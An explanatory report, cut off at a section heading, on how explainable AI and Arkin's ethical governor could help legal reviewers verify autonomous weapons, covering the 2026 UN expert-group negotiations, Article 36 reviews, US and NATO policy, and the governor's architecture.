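# Explainable AI and ethical governors as aids to verifying autonomous weapons

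## What has to be checked in an autonomous weapon, and the two aids proposed

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets on its own. People still design it, switch it on and decide where to send it, but nobody looks at each target and gives the order to fire. In an ordinary attack, the person who does this acts as a check on the weapon. A pilot who sees a school bus in the sights, for example, can hold fire. Without that check, people have to find other ways to establish that the weapon will behave acceptably, mostly before the attack.

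States define these weapons differently, but their diplomats have converged on a common description. On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states discuss the subject under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted a report that characterizes such a system by its capability to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but argues that the formula leaves key questions unresolved. An earlier draft, *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), clarified that a weapon still falls within the description when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. For example, a drone that an officer has programmed to attack tanks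 can still fit the description because its software selects the particular tank.

### From sensor to engagement

A sensor, such as a camera, radar or infrared detector, turns the scene into numbers, and software searches those numbers for objects. The software then classifies each object, usually with a score for how well it matches a category such as "truck" or "incoming missile". Next, it selects a target by some rule, such as the highest score or the nearest threat. To engage the target, the weapon aims or steers, and then fires or detonates. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so an early mistake affects the later steps. If the classifier labels an ambulance as a military truck, the selection rule can work correctly and still pick the ambulance.

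These steps can be spread across several machines. Sari describes networks in which one sensor captures data, an analytical engine processes it, and a weapon somewhere else uses the result. The job each part does may change with the circumstances, so a reviewer cannot always say in advance exactly what the weapon consists of.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles and aircraft, has been autonomous in this sense for more than four decades. Its radar searches the sky and tracks what it finds, a computer compares each object's speed and course with criteria that people have set, and the gun fires at whatever meets them. Navies accept this because a missile skimming the sea can leave a crew only seconds to react. Checking the Phalanx is comparatively manageable because engineers wrote its criteria, they concern quantities that radar measures directly, and few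 civilian objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile.

In earlier AI-assisted drones, a remote pilot selects the target first, and the software takes over only for the final approach. A drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 picked its exact target on its own, according to Ukrainian officers and drone experts interviewed for The New York Times by Kramer (2026) in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Its Russian operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, and it chose the target once it was close. The target was most likely a propane tank, an object its software had learned to recognize. The drone hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians.

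The evidence that this drone was autonomous is fairly strong, although most of it comes from one side of the war. Investigators found a small commercial computer made by Nvidia and no antenna. *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation by the Russian news outlet Meduza, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six and that none of them transmitted radio signals. This is strong evidence against a remote pilot, but it does not settle who or what picked the target, since a drone without an antenna could also fly blindly to fixed coordinates. The evidence that the drone picked its own target is code that Ukrainian officials say they read from the unencrypted computer. Kramer and colleagues did see debris from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs which computer these had carried.

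The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. Its evidence concerns another drone, the V2U, which lacks the parts an operator would need to control it and carries enough computing power to run perception and decision software. Ukraine is experimenting as well. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that the country's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

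### What the law asks of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its principles apply directly to attacks. Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if its planners should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

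The delegates who drafted the GGE on LAWS text provisionally agreed that IHL places obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is therefore still bound by all three principles, and can follow them only by knowing well enough beforehand what the weapon will do. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of every new weapon.

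A classifier's output does not correspond neatly to any of the three principles, because a category such as "bus" is not a legal status. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization most closely associated with IHL, gives an example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus carries soldiers for a while, which can make it a military objective, then returns to carrying only civilians before the strike arrives. The software may label the bus correctly every time and still direct an attack at a protected object. Tanks, warships and military radars pose much less of this risk because they are military by nature, and the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets of that kind.

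The legal duty to take precautions might even require an armed force to use an autonomous weapon if it became more accurate than human decision-makers at some task. Some experts whom Kramer cites similarly argue that a weapon able to examine its target before striking is safer than an artillery shell, which falls wherever the gunner aimed it. Whether that holds for a given weapon depends on how well it performs, which has to be checked.

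### Four different ways of being right

When people say that a machine "works", they can mean several things for which engineers have separate words. Suppose an army orders a drone designed to attack truck-mounted rocket launchers, and the written specification describes a launcher as a truck carrying a rack of parallel tubes.

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. The drone passes, since in every test it attacks trucks with racks of tubes and leaves other vehicles alone. Validation means checking that a system that meets its specification also does what people need in its real setting. The drone fails validation because it would attack a builder's truck loaded with drainpipes. It would be working as specified, but the army's specification describes tubes rather than the launchers the army wanted to attack.

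Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. A reliability figure is of little use unless one knows which requirement and which conditions it refers to. If the drone meets the builder's truck a hundred times and attacks it every time, it has a perfect score against the specification but fails the army's actual need every time. On a test range with no trucks full of drainpipes, it would score well on both counts.

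Predictability is how well people can anticipate a system's actions and their effects in given circumstances. A system that reliably makes the same mistake can be quite predictable and still unfit for use. Predictability also depends partly on who is predicting. An engineer who knows about the drainpipes can predict the drone's mistake exactly, while a commander who doesn't know about them will be surprised. Even the engineer can't predict the effects of an attack on a town without knowing whether builders are working there.

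The Zaporizhzhia drone is a real case that raises the same questions. If its developers trained it to find and strike propane tanks, as Ukrainian officials say, then a direct hit on a tank at a gas station would have met its specification. Unless the station was a military objective, the attack would also have violated distinction, and the fault would lie with the people who chose the target. Verification alone would not reveal the violation. The drone's reliability is a separate question and depends on more than image recognition. This drone flew into a wall, and others that Russia tested failed to detonate.

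### Why learned models are hard to check

In traditional software, a programmer writes the rules. An inspector can read them, follow each branch and check what happens when a value is just above or below a threshold. A machine-learning system, as Kramer explains, derives its own rules from patterns in large amounts of data. This lets it cope with situations nobody foresaw, but also means nobody can fully predict what it might do.

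Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or more adjustable numbers. Developers feed the network thousands of labelled pictures in batches, and after each batch a training procedure changes the numbers slightly to bring the network's answers closer to the labels. The trained network sorts pictures well, but no single number in it defines a propane tank. It may have learned the shape of the tank, or something that tended to appear in the same pictures, such as the forecourt around it or the colour that one supplier paints its equipment. Developers cannot readily tell which by reading the numbers.

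Verification needs a specification, and nobody knows how to write a complete one for what a truck looks like in pixels, which is why developers turned to machine learning. They can specify a result, for example that the network should correctly label at least 95 of every 100 test pictures, but such a requirement doesn't cover how the network treats other pictures.

Testers cannot check every possible picture. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 different forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long. Most of these images are noise, but the ones that could show a real street, field or harbour are still far too many to test. Testers therefore have to use a sample, which supports conclusions only about conditions that resemble it. Snow, smoke, a new camera or an unfamiliar town may change the results. An opponent may also change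 them by learning what the software looks for and covering it up or painting it on something else.

The drone expert Vadym Kushnikov told Kramer that developers had trained the Zaporizhzhia drone in virtual reality. Such training is cheap and safe, but it does not show how closely the simulated world matched the real one. The published account does not connect the training to the crash into the wall. In *Governing autonomous weapon systems*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch research institute, Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs observe more generally that machine learning can produce outputs that are hard to predict, which makes it difficult to assess a weapon's expected consequences at the trial stage.

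### The two aids

The Hague study sorts proposals for governing autonomous weapons into three groups: broad frameworks such as "meaningful human control", legal measures ranging from better legal reviews to a total ban, and technological measures, which include explainable AI and the ethical governor. The study also drew on a December 2019 workshop with about twenty legal, military, political and technology experts. One insight from the workshop was that explainable AI and ethical governors may be "useful or even necessary to improve the verifiability and reliability of weapon systems".

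Explainable AI is a family of methods for explaining why a model produced an output or how it behaves in general. These methods are useful because nobody can simply read a learned model's rules. Chavannes and colleagues describe explainable AI as a way of justifying an algorithm's outputs in quantitative terms, so that operators understand the system better and can oversee it more meaningfully. Their example is face-recognition software that reports to an operator, with 99.9% certainty, that an object looks like a face. Other methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result. When Chavannes and colleagues wrote, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was already bringing such techniques into military technology. For the drone in the earlier example, a good explanation of its output would mention the tubes, which might lead an engineer to think of drainpipes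 before the army deployed the drone.

An ethical governor is a component between a weapon's decision software and its actuators, the parts that steer, fire or release. It checks each proposed attack against encoded rules, then permits or suppresses it. In the chain described above, it sits between target selection and engagement. The idea goes back to the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Chavannes and colleagues present the governor as an independent algorithm that makes two successive checks and leaves the design of the rest of the weapon unchanged. It first checks whether the proposed attack meets the requirements of IHL and, if so, whether the attack responds directly to the operational orders. If the attack fails either check, the governor prevents the weapon from locking on to the target.

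Suppose the orders for a mission cover enemy radar stations north of a river. If the weapon's software proposes a hospital, the governor blocks the attack at the legal check without consulting the orders. If the software proposes a radar station south of the river, the proposal passes the legal check because the target is lawful, but fails the check against the orders. A radar station north of the river passes both checks, provided that the attack also satisfies the other legal rules. Because an attack must pass both checks, orders can only narrow what the law allows. The governor can decide whether an attack may go ahead without any account of how the targeting model arrived at the proposal.

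According to the Hague paper, supporters argue that a governor could become better than humans at assessing the legality of algorithmic decisions, because it works faster and can evaluate the algorithmic processes themselves. They add that armed forces could extend it to unarmed systems that help with targeting, or use it in addition to human control.

Chavannes and colleagues placed each proposal where it would take effect in a life cycle of four phases: production, proliferation (the spread of the technology to other states and groups), deployment and use. Few proposals address proliferation, which appears to be a gap. They place explainable AI and the ethical governor in the deployment and use phases, and they want other non-legal measures to start earlier, in research and development, where private contractors do much of the work. One such measure is a code of conduct, by which they mean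 a manual that lists the technological requirements for a given military objective. They also want armed forces to combine explainable AI with training, so that operators do not misread what the system shows them. They warn that technological solutions in general "cannot stand alone" and can emerge only in a society, political system and profession that already take the principles behind them seriously.

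## What law and policy require a reviewer to establish

An explanation or a governor helps a reviewer only if it relates to something that the law or the armed force's policy requires the reviewer to establish. The main legal duty to examine a weapon before using it comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty containing many of today's rules on attacks.

### The duty to review a new weapon

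Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty also covers imported weapons and new methods of warfare. Each state chooses its own procedure, but military or defence ministry lawyers typically lead the review and ask engineers, doctors and planners for evidence. The state need not publish the result, and no international body checks it.

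The reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the particular weapon, as treaties ban poison gas and blinding lasers, and then applies two general bans. A weapon must not by its nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, which depends mostly on the warhead. It also must not be indiscriminate by nature, which it is if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Software can make a weapon indiscriminate even if its warhead is ordinary.

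Because the duty concerns "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions. In the earlier example of a drone that attacks truck-mounted rocket launchers, a lawyer might approve it for open desert but not for towns, where it could mistake trucks carrying drainpipes for launchers. Reviewers generally consider how the armed force expects to use the weapon, not every conceivable misuse. Planners therefore have to describe the expected use precisely enough for the lawyer to assess it.

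More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and Türkiye have not. The ICRC has long argued that these states should review their weapons too, because a state can hardly avoid using unlawful weapons if it never checks for them. The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

The UN expert group again debated how far the duty extends in the week of 31 August 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an unofficial transcript of that debate made by speech-recognition software, so it is a better guide to the delegations' positions than to their exact words. The chair had brought the paragraph on legal reviews into line with the wording of Article 36. Türkiye objected to importing language from a treaty it had not joined. The United States wanted the paragraph to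 mention only new weapons, as the treaty does, and opposed a duty to conduct reviews across the whole life cycle. On the last day Türkiye agreed to join the consensus, but a further United Nations transcript records its understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. Türkiye added that its acceptance did not mean it recognized the text as settled customary law, which would bind states whether or not they had joined the treaty.

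### Why a learning system is harder to review than a shell

A gunner decides where an artillery shell goes. The reviewer measures the blast, the fragments and how far rounds stray from the aim point. These results depend on a few physical quantities, such as range, wind and temperature, and change gradually with them, so test firings at several ranges give a fair idea of what happens at the ranges in between. Whether a particular attack respects distinction and proportionality is mostly for the commander to judge at the time.

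An autonomous weapon carries out part of that later work itself, so the reviewer has to consider that work months or years before any attack. Testers also can't interpolate between test pictures as they can between tested distances. A classifier that recognizes a launcher in full sun and at dusk may still misidentify it when a fence's shadow falls across it at noon. The software may also change, and New Zealand told the expert group that a state might need a review just to determine whether a modification was substantial enough to require one.

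It can even be unclear what the reviewer should examine. Earlier drafts from the expert group described an autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated" combination of parts, which would have left out equipment the weapon could work without. Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The adopted description requires only that the parts operate together and can identify, select and engage a target. Sari argues that, read literally, it could cover sensors and analytical software merely because they might feed into an attack, and that states might then have to review them under Article 36. It is not clear whether the delegates intended this.

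For a purchased weapon, a company may hold the evidence. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies of the expert group's 2026 report, finds that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. In its closing statement, Türkiye rejected any reading that would require sharing source code or training data. A reviewer who needs either the code or the data to understand a targeting model will probably have to rely on the purchase contract for access, which it may be too late to negotiate by the time of the review.

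### From legal duties to questions

IHL places duties on people, so a reviewer should ask whether the people who use the machine will be able to comply, rather than simply whether the machine "complies". For the launcher drone, the main duties raise questions like the following.

| Legal duty | What the reviewer has to find out | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| No indiscriminate weapons | Can a commander direct the drone at military objectives and limit what it does in the places where the army expects to use it? | Tests in those conditions; working limits on area and time |
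| Distinction | Which civilian objects does the drone mistake for launchers, how often, and in what surroundings? | Error rates for each setting; an account of which features the model uses |
| Proportionality | Can the commander estimate the civilian harm before launch, for every place where the drone might strike? | Warhead data; information about civilians in the search area |
| Precautions in attack | Who verifies the target, using what information, and how can the attack be called off? | Trials with real operators; tests of the abort function |
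| Responsibility for violations | After an unlawful strike, could investigators establish what caused it and who made the relevant decisions? | Logs, software versions and records of orders |

A reviewer cannot answer any of these questions from a performance figure without knowing the conditions of use. Suppose the drone mistakes one civilian truck in a thousand for a launcher, and that its errors are independent. If it examines five trucks while crossing a desert, the chance of at least one false identification is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. If it examines 2,000 trucks around a city, the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. A commander could reasonably send the drone into the desert but not over the city, even though its error rate is the same in both places. The assumption of independence is also optimistic. If the drone mistakes drainpipes for launch tubes, it may misidentify every truck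 that leaves a particular building supplier.

The rolling text of 18 December 2025 by the GGE on LAWS addressed this problem by focusing on effects. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires in the circumstances. It also listed ways to limit those effects, including restrictions on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Under the text, the weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and it should either allow people to deactivate it in time or have a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

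An ethical governor could enforce many of these limits. To enforce a rule against striking outside a certain area, for example, it needs only a position and a boundary. Other legal duties, such as proportionality, are much harder to write as rules for a machine.

### Four words in the UN expert group

The December text did not contain the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" or "explainability", which usually appear in discussions of trustworthy military AI. Traceability means being able to reconstruct from records which data, software, settings and people led to an outcome, whereas explainability concerns why the system produced it. The closest the text came to either was a recommendation that states provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

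*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting on 28 January 2026 between the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and observers to the convention. Participants pointed out that the text no longer included agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, called for all four concepts to return, because an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects depends on them.

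They were back by the summer. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text of 5 June and a draft final report of 7 July. The ICRC pointed out in August that paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required the weapons' operation and functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It connected this paragraph to the prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. In its view, the two provisions together put into practice the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

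The chair then suggested removing "adequately", which some delegations had found ambiguous, from the July wording and adding that a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, should be predictable. These changes shaped much of the September debate.

Russia objected that predictability, traceability and explainability had no clear meaning and that it was unclear how states would apply them in practice. It offered to help define them but said it would have difficulty accepting them without definitions. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which are not terms of IHL, have no common interpretation and leave it unclear what engineers would have to build. The United Arab Emirates supported an appropriate level of predictability and reliability but did not want concepts without an agreed definition to become absolute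 technical requirements.

Pakistan answered by linking each term to a duty that applies before or after an attack. Before an attack, people have to determine from the anticipated effects whether using the weapon will comply with IHL. They can do that only if the weapon is predictable, meaning that they can anticipate its behaviour. The determination is meaningful only if the weapon is also reliable, meaning that it consistently behaves as anticipated. After an attack, a state has to hold individuals accountable and investigate properly, which Pakistan argued is impossible without traceability and explainability. Brazil grouped the terms in the same way and derived predictability and reliability directly from the duty to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

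Pakistan's account is useful to a reviewer because it ties each term to a task someone has to perform. Its case is strongest for predictability and reliability, since a commander with no idea what a weapon will do can't judge the attack. Its case for explainability is weaker, because investigators might establish from logs that an officer sent a drone into a town against its operating instructions, and they could hold the officer accountable without learning why the model picked a particular truck. They would need to know more if everyone had followed the instructions and the drone still attacked a bus.

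Türkiye objected for a different reason. It argued that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems and that, without the word "adequately", the paragraph might require a guarantee nobody can give for any complex system, including one with a human operator. France also wanted the word restored, because full explainability may not always be possible or necessary when a weapon uses machine learning. This is reasonable as engineering, but "adequately" still leaves the reviewer to decide how much predictability and explainability is enough, which ought to depend on where the army will use the weapon.

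The United States made the most far-reaching objection, saying that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon system. It was open to some of the terms if the text explained how they relate to distinction, proportionality and precautions. Its own proposal called for testing and evaluation to assess reliability and dropped the other three terms. Ireland answered this kind of argument by saying that IHL is a minimum and that the convention exists partly to develop it for particular weapons. It cited Amended Protocol II, the convention's rules on mines and booby traps, as a precedent because it includes engineering requirements absent from general IHL.

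That protocol sets definite limits for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. A manufacturer can test whether its mines meet these limits, and a reviewer can check the results. States could in principle set similar limits on how often an autonomous weapon may misidentify civilian objects, though they would have to agree on the test conditions, but a figure for explainability is much harder to think of.

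The delegations also disagreed about what testing should involve. The chair wanted to rule out testing on a real battlefield, and Brazil warned against wording that might permit it. Ireland thought purely virtual simulations were too weak to show how a weapon would perform in changing situations. The ICRC proposed simulations that, as far as feasible, represent the expected operational environment and can assess the weapon's performance there. In a separate United Nations transcript, another delegation argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat because the systems have cognitive limitations and may have algorithmic bias.

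### The adopted report and the Review Conference

The group circulated a revised draft on 3 September and adopted its final report by consensus the next day. The evidence about what happened to the four words is mixed. According to a United Nations transcript, the provisions that one delegation listed late in the session as ones it especially wanted to preserve included reliability, predictability and traceability, but not explainability. Rain Liivoja, a lawyer at the University of Queensland, wrote afterwards that the group had repeatedly considered the phrase "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on it, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

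Neither statement settles the final wording, because the delegation spoke before the last negotiations had finished and Liivoja's remark concerns only one phrase. Both are consistent with a text that kept some of the words without the qualifier, or with a late deletion. A reviewer who wants to rely on any of the four should quote the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, rather than a draft.

The report is not a treaty, so a state's binding duties still come from IHL and the treaties it has joined. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to obligations a state already has. For a reviewer today, the report is evidence of what states were prepared to accept together.

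This may change, though not quickly. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block that mandate because the convention works by consensus. The expert group instead received a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the draft is complete.

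Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. JURIST reports that the Swiss president of the conference defended the compromise as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. An army that buys an autonomous weapon in the meantime will have to review it without an international standard for explainability.

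### What US and NATO policy add

Armed forces can set stricter requirements for themselves than the law does. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that leave the people who command and operate a weapon "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and lawyers must review the weapons at both stages. Some defensive weapons that people supervise, such as those protecting ships against sudden or massed attacks, are exempt from the senior approval.

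It also sets technical requirements that a reviewer can turn into tests. Verification, validation and realistic trials have to show that the weapon functions as anticipated against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. An ethical governor could do part of this, since it would check each attack against orders and block any outside the permitted area or after the permitted time.

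Depending on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, the 2023 directive requires designers to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Those personnel need not include the operator. An engineer who can explain the training data to a review board might satisfy the requirement even if the soldier launching the drone cannot explain it.

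The directive and the American position in Geneva are compatible. The United States accepts explainability as a design requirement in its own policy, which it can revise or waive, but does not accept that international law contains a general duty to understand a weapon. The distinction makes little practical difference to a reviewer in Washington while the directive is in force. A state that buys the same weapon cannot rely on the directive in its own review, although the American test reports might be useful evidence.

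NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under explainability and traceability, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods and procedures. Reliability requires well-defined uses and testing within those uses throughout the life cycle. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

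The allies have committed to these principles but left much for a reviewer to work out. The phrase "appropriately understandable" does not specify which explanations an engineer should produce or how to check that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what caused the model's output. Predictability is not one of the six principles, and Liivoja finds that national policies on military AI also largely avoid the term, even though it has become central to the UN negotiations.

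### Does the law require explainability?

No general IHL treaty requires weapons to be explainable, so the argument concerns what existing duties imply. Natalie Salmanowitz linked explainability to legality early on, in the 2018 Lawfare essay *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers developed a fuller case in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021). They accept that IHL does not regulate opaque AI directly, but argue that using a fully opaque system could still violate the law. In their account, armed forces want AI for complicated tasks in changing surroundings, and these tasks push developers towards models that are harder to understand. People using such a model may be unable to foresee or explain its behaviour, which can prevent them from meeting key legal requirements.

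For example, a commander who knows only the launcher drone's test record has no reason to avoid a construction site. An explanation that mentions the tubes would help the commander take precautions, and the reviewer could forbid using the drone where such loads are common.

Critics could reply that a test with a drainpipe truck would have revealed the same mistake, without any account of how the model works. The legal question is whether people can anticipate a weapon's effects, and they often do so from experience alone. A gunner doesn't need to understand the chemistry of a propellant to know how far a shell will travel. This reply is strong when testers can list the important conditions in advance, but weaker when they can't, because they have to think of a drainpipe truck before they can test one. An explanation can suggest which tests are missing, even if only the tests show how often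 the mistake occurs.

In 2021, the ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Explaining a weapon's effects is less demanding than explaining every step inside its neural network. For example, a reviewer might be able to explain why a drone restricted to a stretch of sea empty of civilian ships can strike only warships, while knowing little about how its classifier distinguishes one hull from another.

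Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, thinks people expect too much of explainability. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so the issue does not arise for them, and that most military AI systems use fairly simple models that are easy to explain. For opaque systems, he thinks explanations mainly help designers and people who look for faults, and are much less relevant to the weapon's users. He considers good cooperation between people and machines more important. He also warns that operators may trust a system too readily because it is supposed to be explainable.

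Wood's argument counts against a general rule that operators must receive an explanation for each target, but it does not remove the case for explanations during a legal review. A reviewer, like a designer, has time to investigate a fault and can send the weapon back for changes. If explanations are most useful to people who can do this, they may be quite valuable before deployment and of little use in the seconds before an attack. Wood's claim that most military models are simple may also soon be out of date. If Ukrainian officials are right about its software, the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia is already a counterexample.

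Liivoja's argument concerns predictability more than explainability, but it applies to both. He recognizes that predictability has a basis in existing IHL and can be assessed technically. But he also argues that the concept is open-ended, that its criteria are hard to fix in advance, that being unpredictable to an enemy has military value, and that predictability is hard to separate from reliability, traceability and explainability. He concludes that a future instrument should state what predictability requires in substance instead of using the term without defining it.

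A weapon can be predictable to its own commander and still surprise an opponent who lacks the same information, though that information can leak. An explanation of what a drone looks for would help a reviewer, but an enemy who obtained it could use it to deceive the drone. States therefore have a reason to restrict access to explanations, which makes outside scrutiny harder.

On balance, the sceptics are right that current law contains no separate duty to make a weapon explainable, but Kwik and van Engers are also right that a state can break the law by using a weapon it does not understand well enough. The law requires that people can direct the weapon at lawful targets and can anticipate and limit its effects. Testing may be enough to establish this for a narrow use, such as defending a warship in open water. For a drone that searches a town, tests will cover only a small part of what it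 could meet, so a reviewer might need a trustworthy explanation to judge whether the results apply there. If the developers cannot provide one, and neither further tests nor tighter limits on use resolve the doubt, the reviewer should not approve that use.

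## How an ethical governor decides whether to permit an attack

A reviewer who approves a weapon only for certain targets and places needs some assurance that it will stay within those limits once it is in the air, and an ethical governor is meant to provide that assurance. The best-documented design comes from Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the design's parts, its algorithm and two simulated missions.

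*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes an artificial "conscience" that limits a robot's actions according to the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when and how its members may fire). It is Arkin's final report to the US Army Research Office, which funded the project. The project also ran an online survey in which 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a man in his 20s or 30s who already liked robots, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

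In his first report on the design, from 2007, Arkin warned that these first steps were "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Bruce Schneier, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, 2008). He later told Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project "and get little or no feedback", and he did not know whether the Department of Defense intended to use the design.

### The comparison with a steam engine

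The ethical governor is named after the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The engine spins two metal balls on hinged arms. As it speeds up, the balls swing outwards and pull on a linkage that narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. This keeps the speed within limits whatever machinery the engine is driving. Arkin and his co-authors wanted the same arrangement for a robot, with ethical limits in place of mechanical ones.

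An ethical governor differs from Watt's governor in two ways. The engine's speed acts directly on the balls of Watt's governor, whereas a hospital affects an ethical governor only if a sensor or a map has recorded it. Watt's governor also corrects the engine's speed by degrees, while an ethical governor mostly either permits an attack or forbids it.

The formal aim is short. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) stand for the response that the robot's control software proposes, and let U be the set of all impermissible lethal responses. No member of U may reach the actuators. The governor G therefore has to work as follows:

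- G(ρ) = ø if ρ belongs to U
- G(ρ) = ρ otherwise

The symbol ø is the null response, meaning the robot does not fire. In the later *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner also allow the governor to replace the null response with an acceptable alternative.

This definition covers lethal responses only, so the governor does not check where the robot flies or what it films. It also treats holding fire as always permissible, which gives the governor a safe default whenever it rejects an attack. That assumption is reasonable for a drone hunting for targets, but less so for a gun that protects a ship's crew from an incoming missile.

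The definition gives no way to tell whether a response belongs to U. The rest of the design is meant to determine this from evidence and rules.

### What happens to a proposed attack

Arkin and colleagues describe the governor as a "bolt-on" component and a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion before the robot uses lethal force. A proposed attack goes first to the evidence generator, which also receives sensor data, information about the target and mission details such as the boundaries of the kill zones (the areas where the robot may attack). The design also allows for intelligence from the US military's data network.

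The evidence generator turns all this into assertions, short statements that a logic program can use, such as that the target is inside a kill zone or close to a medical facility. An important one is TargetDiscriminated, which means that the software has identified the target confidently enough. In the formal design, perception software gives each object a class and a degree of certainty, and people set a threshold for each class before the mission. If the threshold for a combatant is 0.9, a figure classed as a combatant with certainty 0.93 passes, but one at 0.8 does not, and the robot might then move to get a better view. The design assumes accurate perception, although Arkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that such accuracy was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

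The assertions go onto a blackboard, a shared memory that other parts of the governor can read. The evidence generator recomputes them every time the control software proposes a response, so if a target has driven out of the kill zone, the new assertions should no longer place it inside.

The rules come from a separate store with two parts. Long-term memory holds constraints from the laws of war, which apply to every mission. Changing these constraints requires special permission from two people. Short-term memory holds constraints from the rules of engagement for the current mission. A component called the constraint marshaller fetches the active constraints from both and passes them to the constraint interpreter, which compares them with the assertions on the blackboard. In the prototype, the interpreter was a logic program written in Lisp.

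If the interpreter does not rule out the attack, the collateral damage estimator searches for a way to carry it out with acceptable harm. The last component, the lethality permitter, controls which commands reach the actuators. When it receives a suppression message, it replaces the proposed attack with a nonlethal response. In the prototype, the robot then continued its mission. The governor also reports which constraint caused the refusal, so that the planning software or a human commander can choose another course.

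### One constraint, field by field

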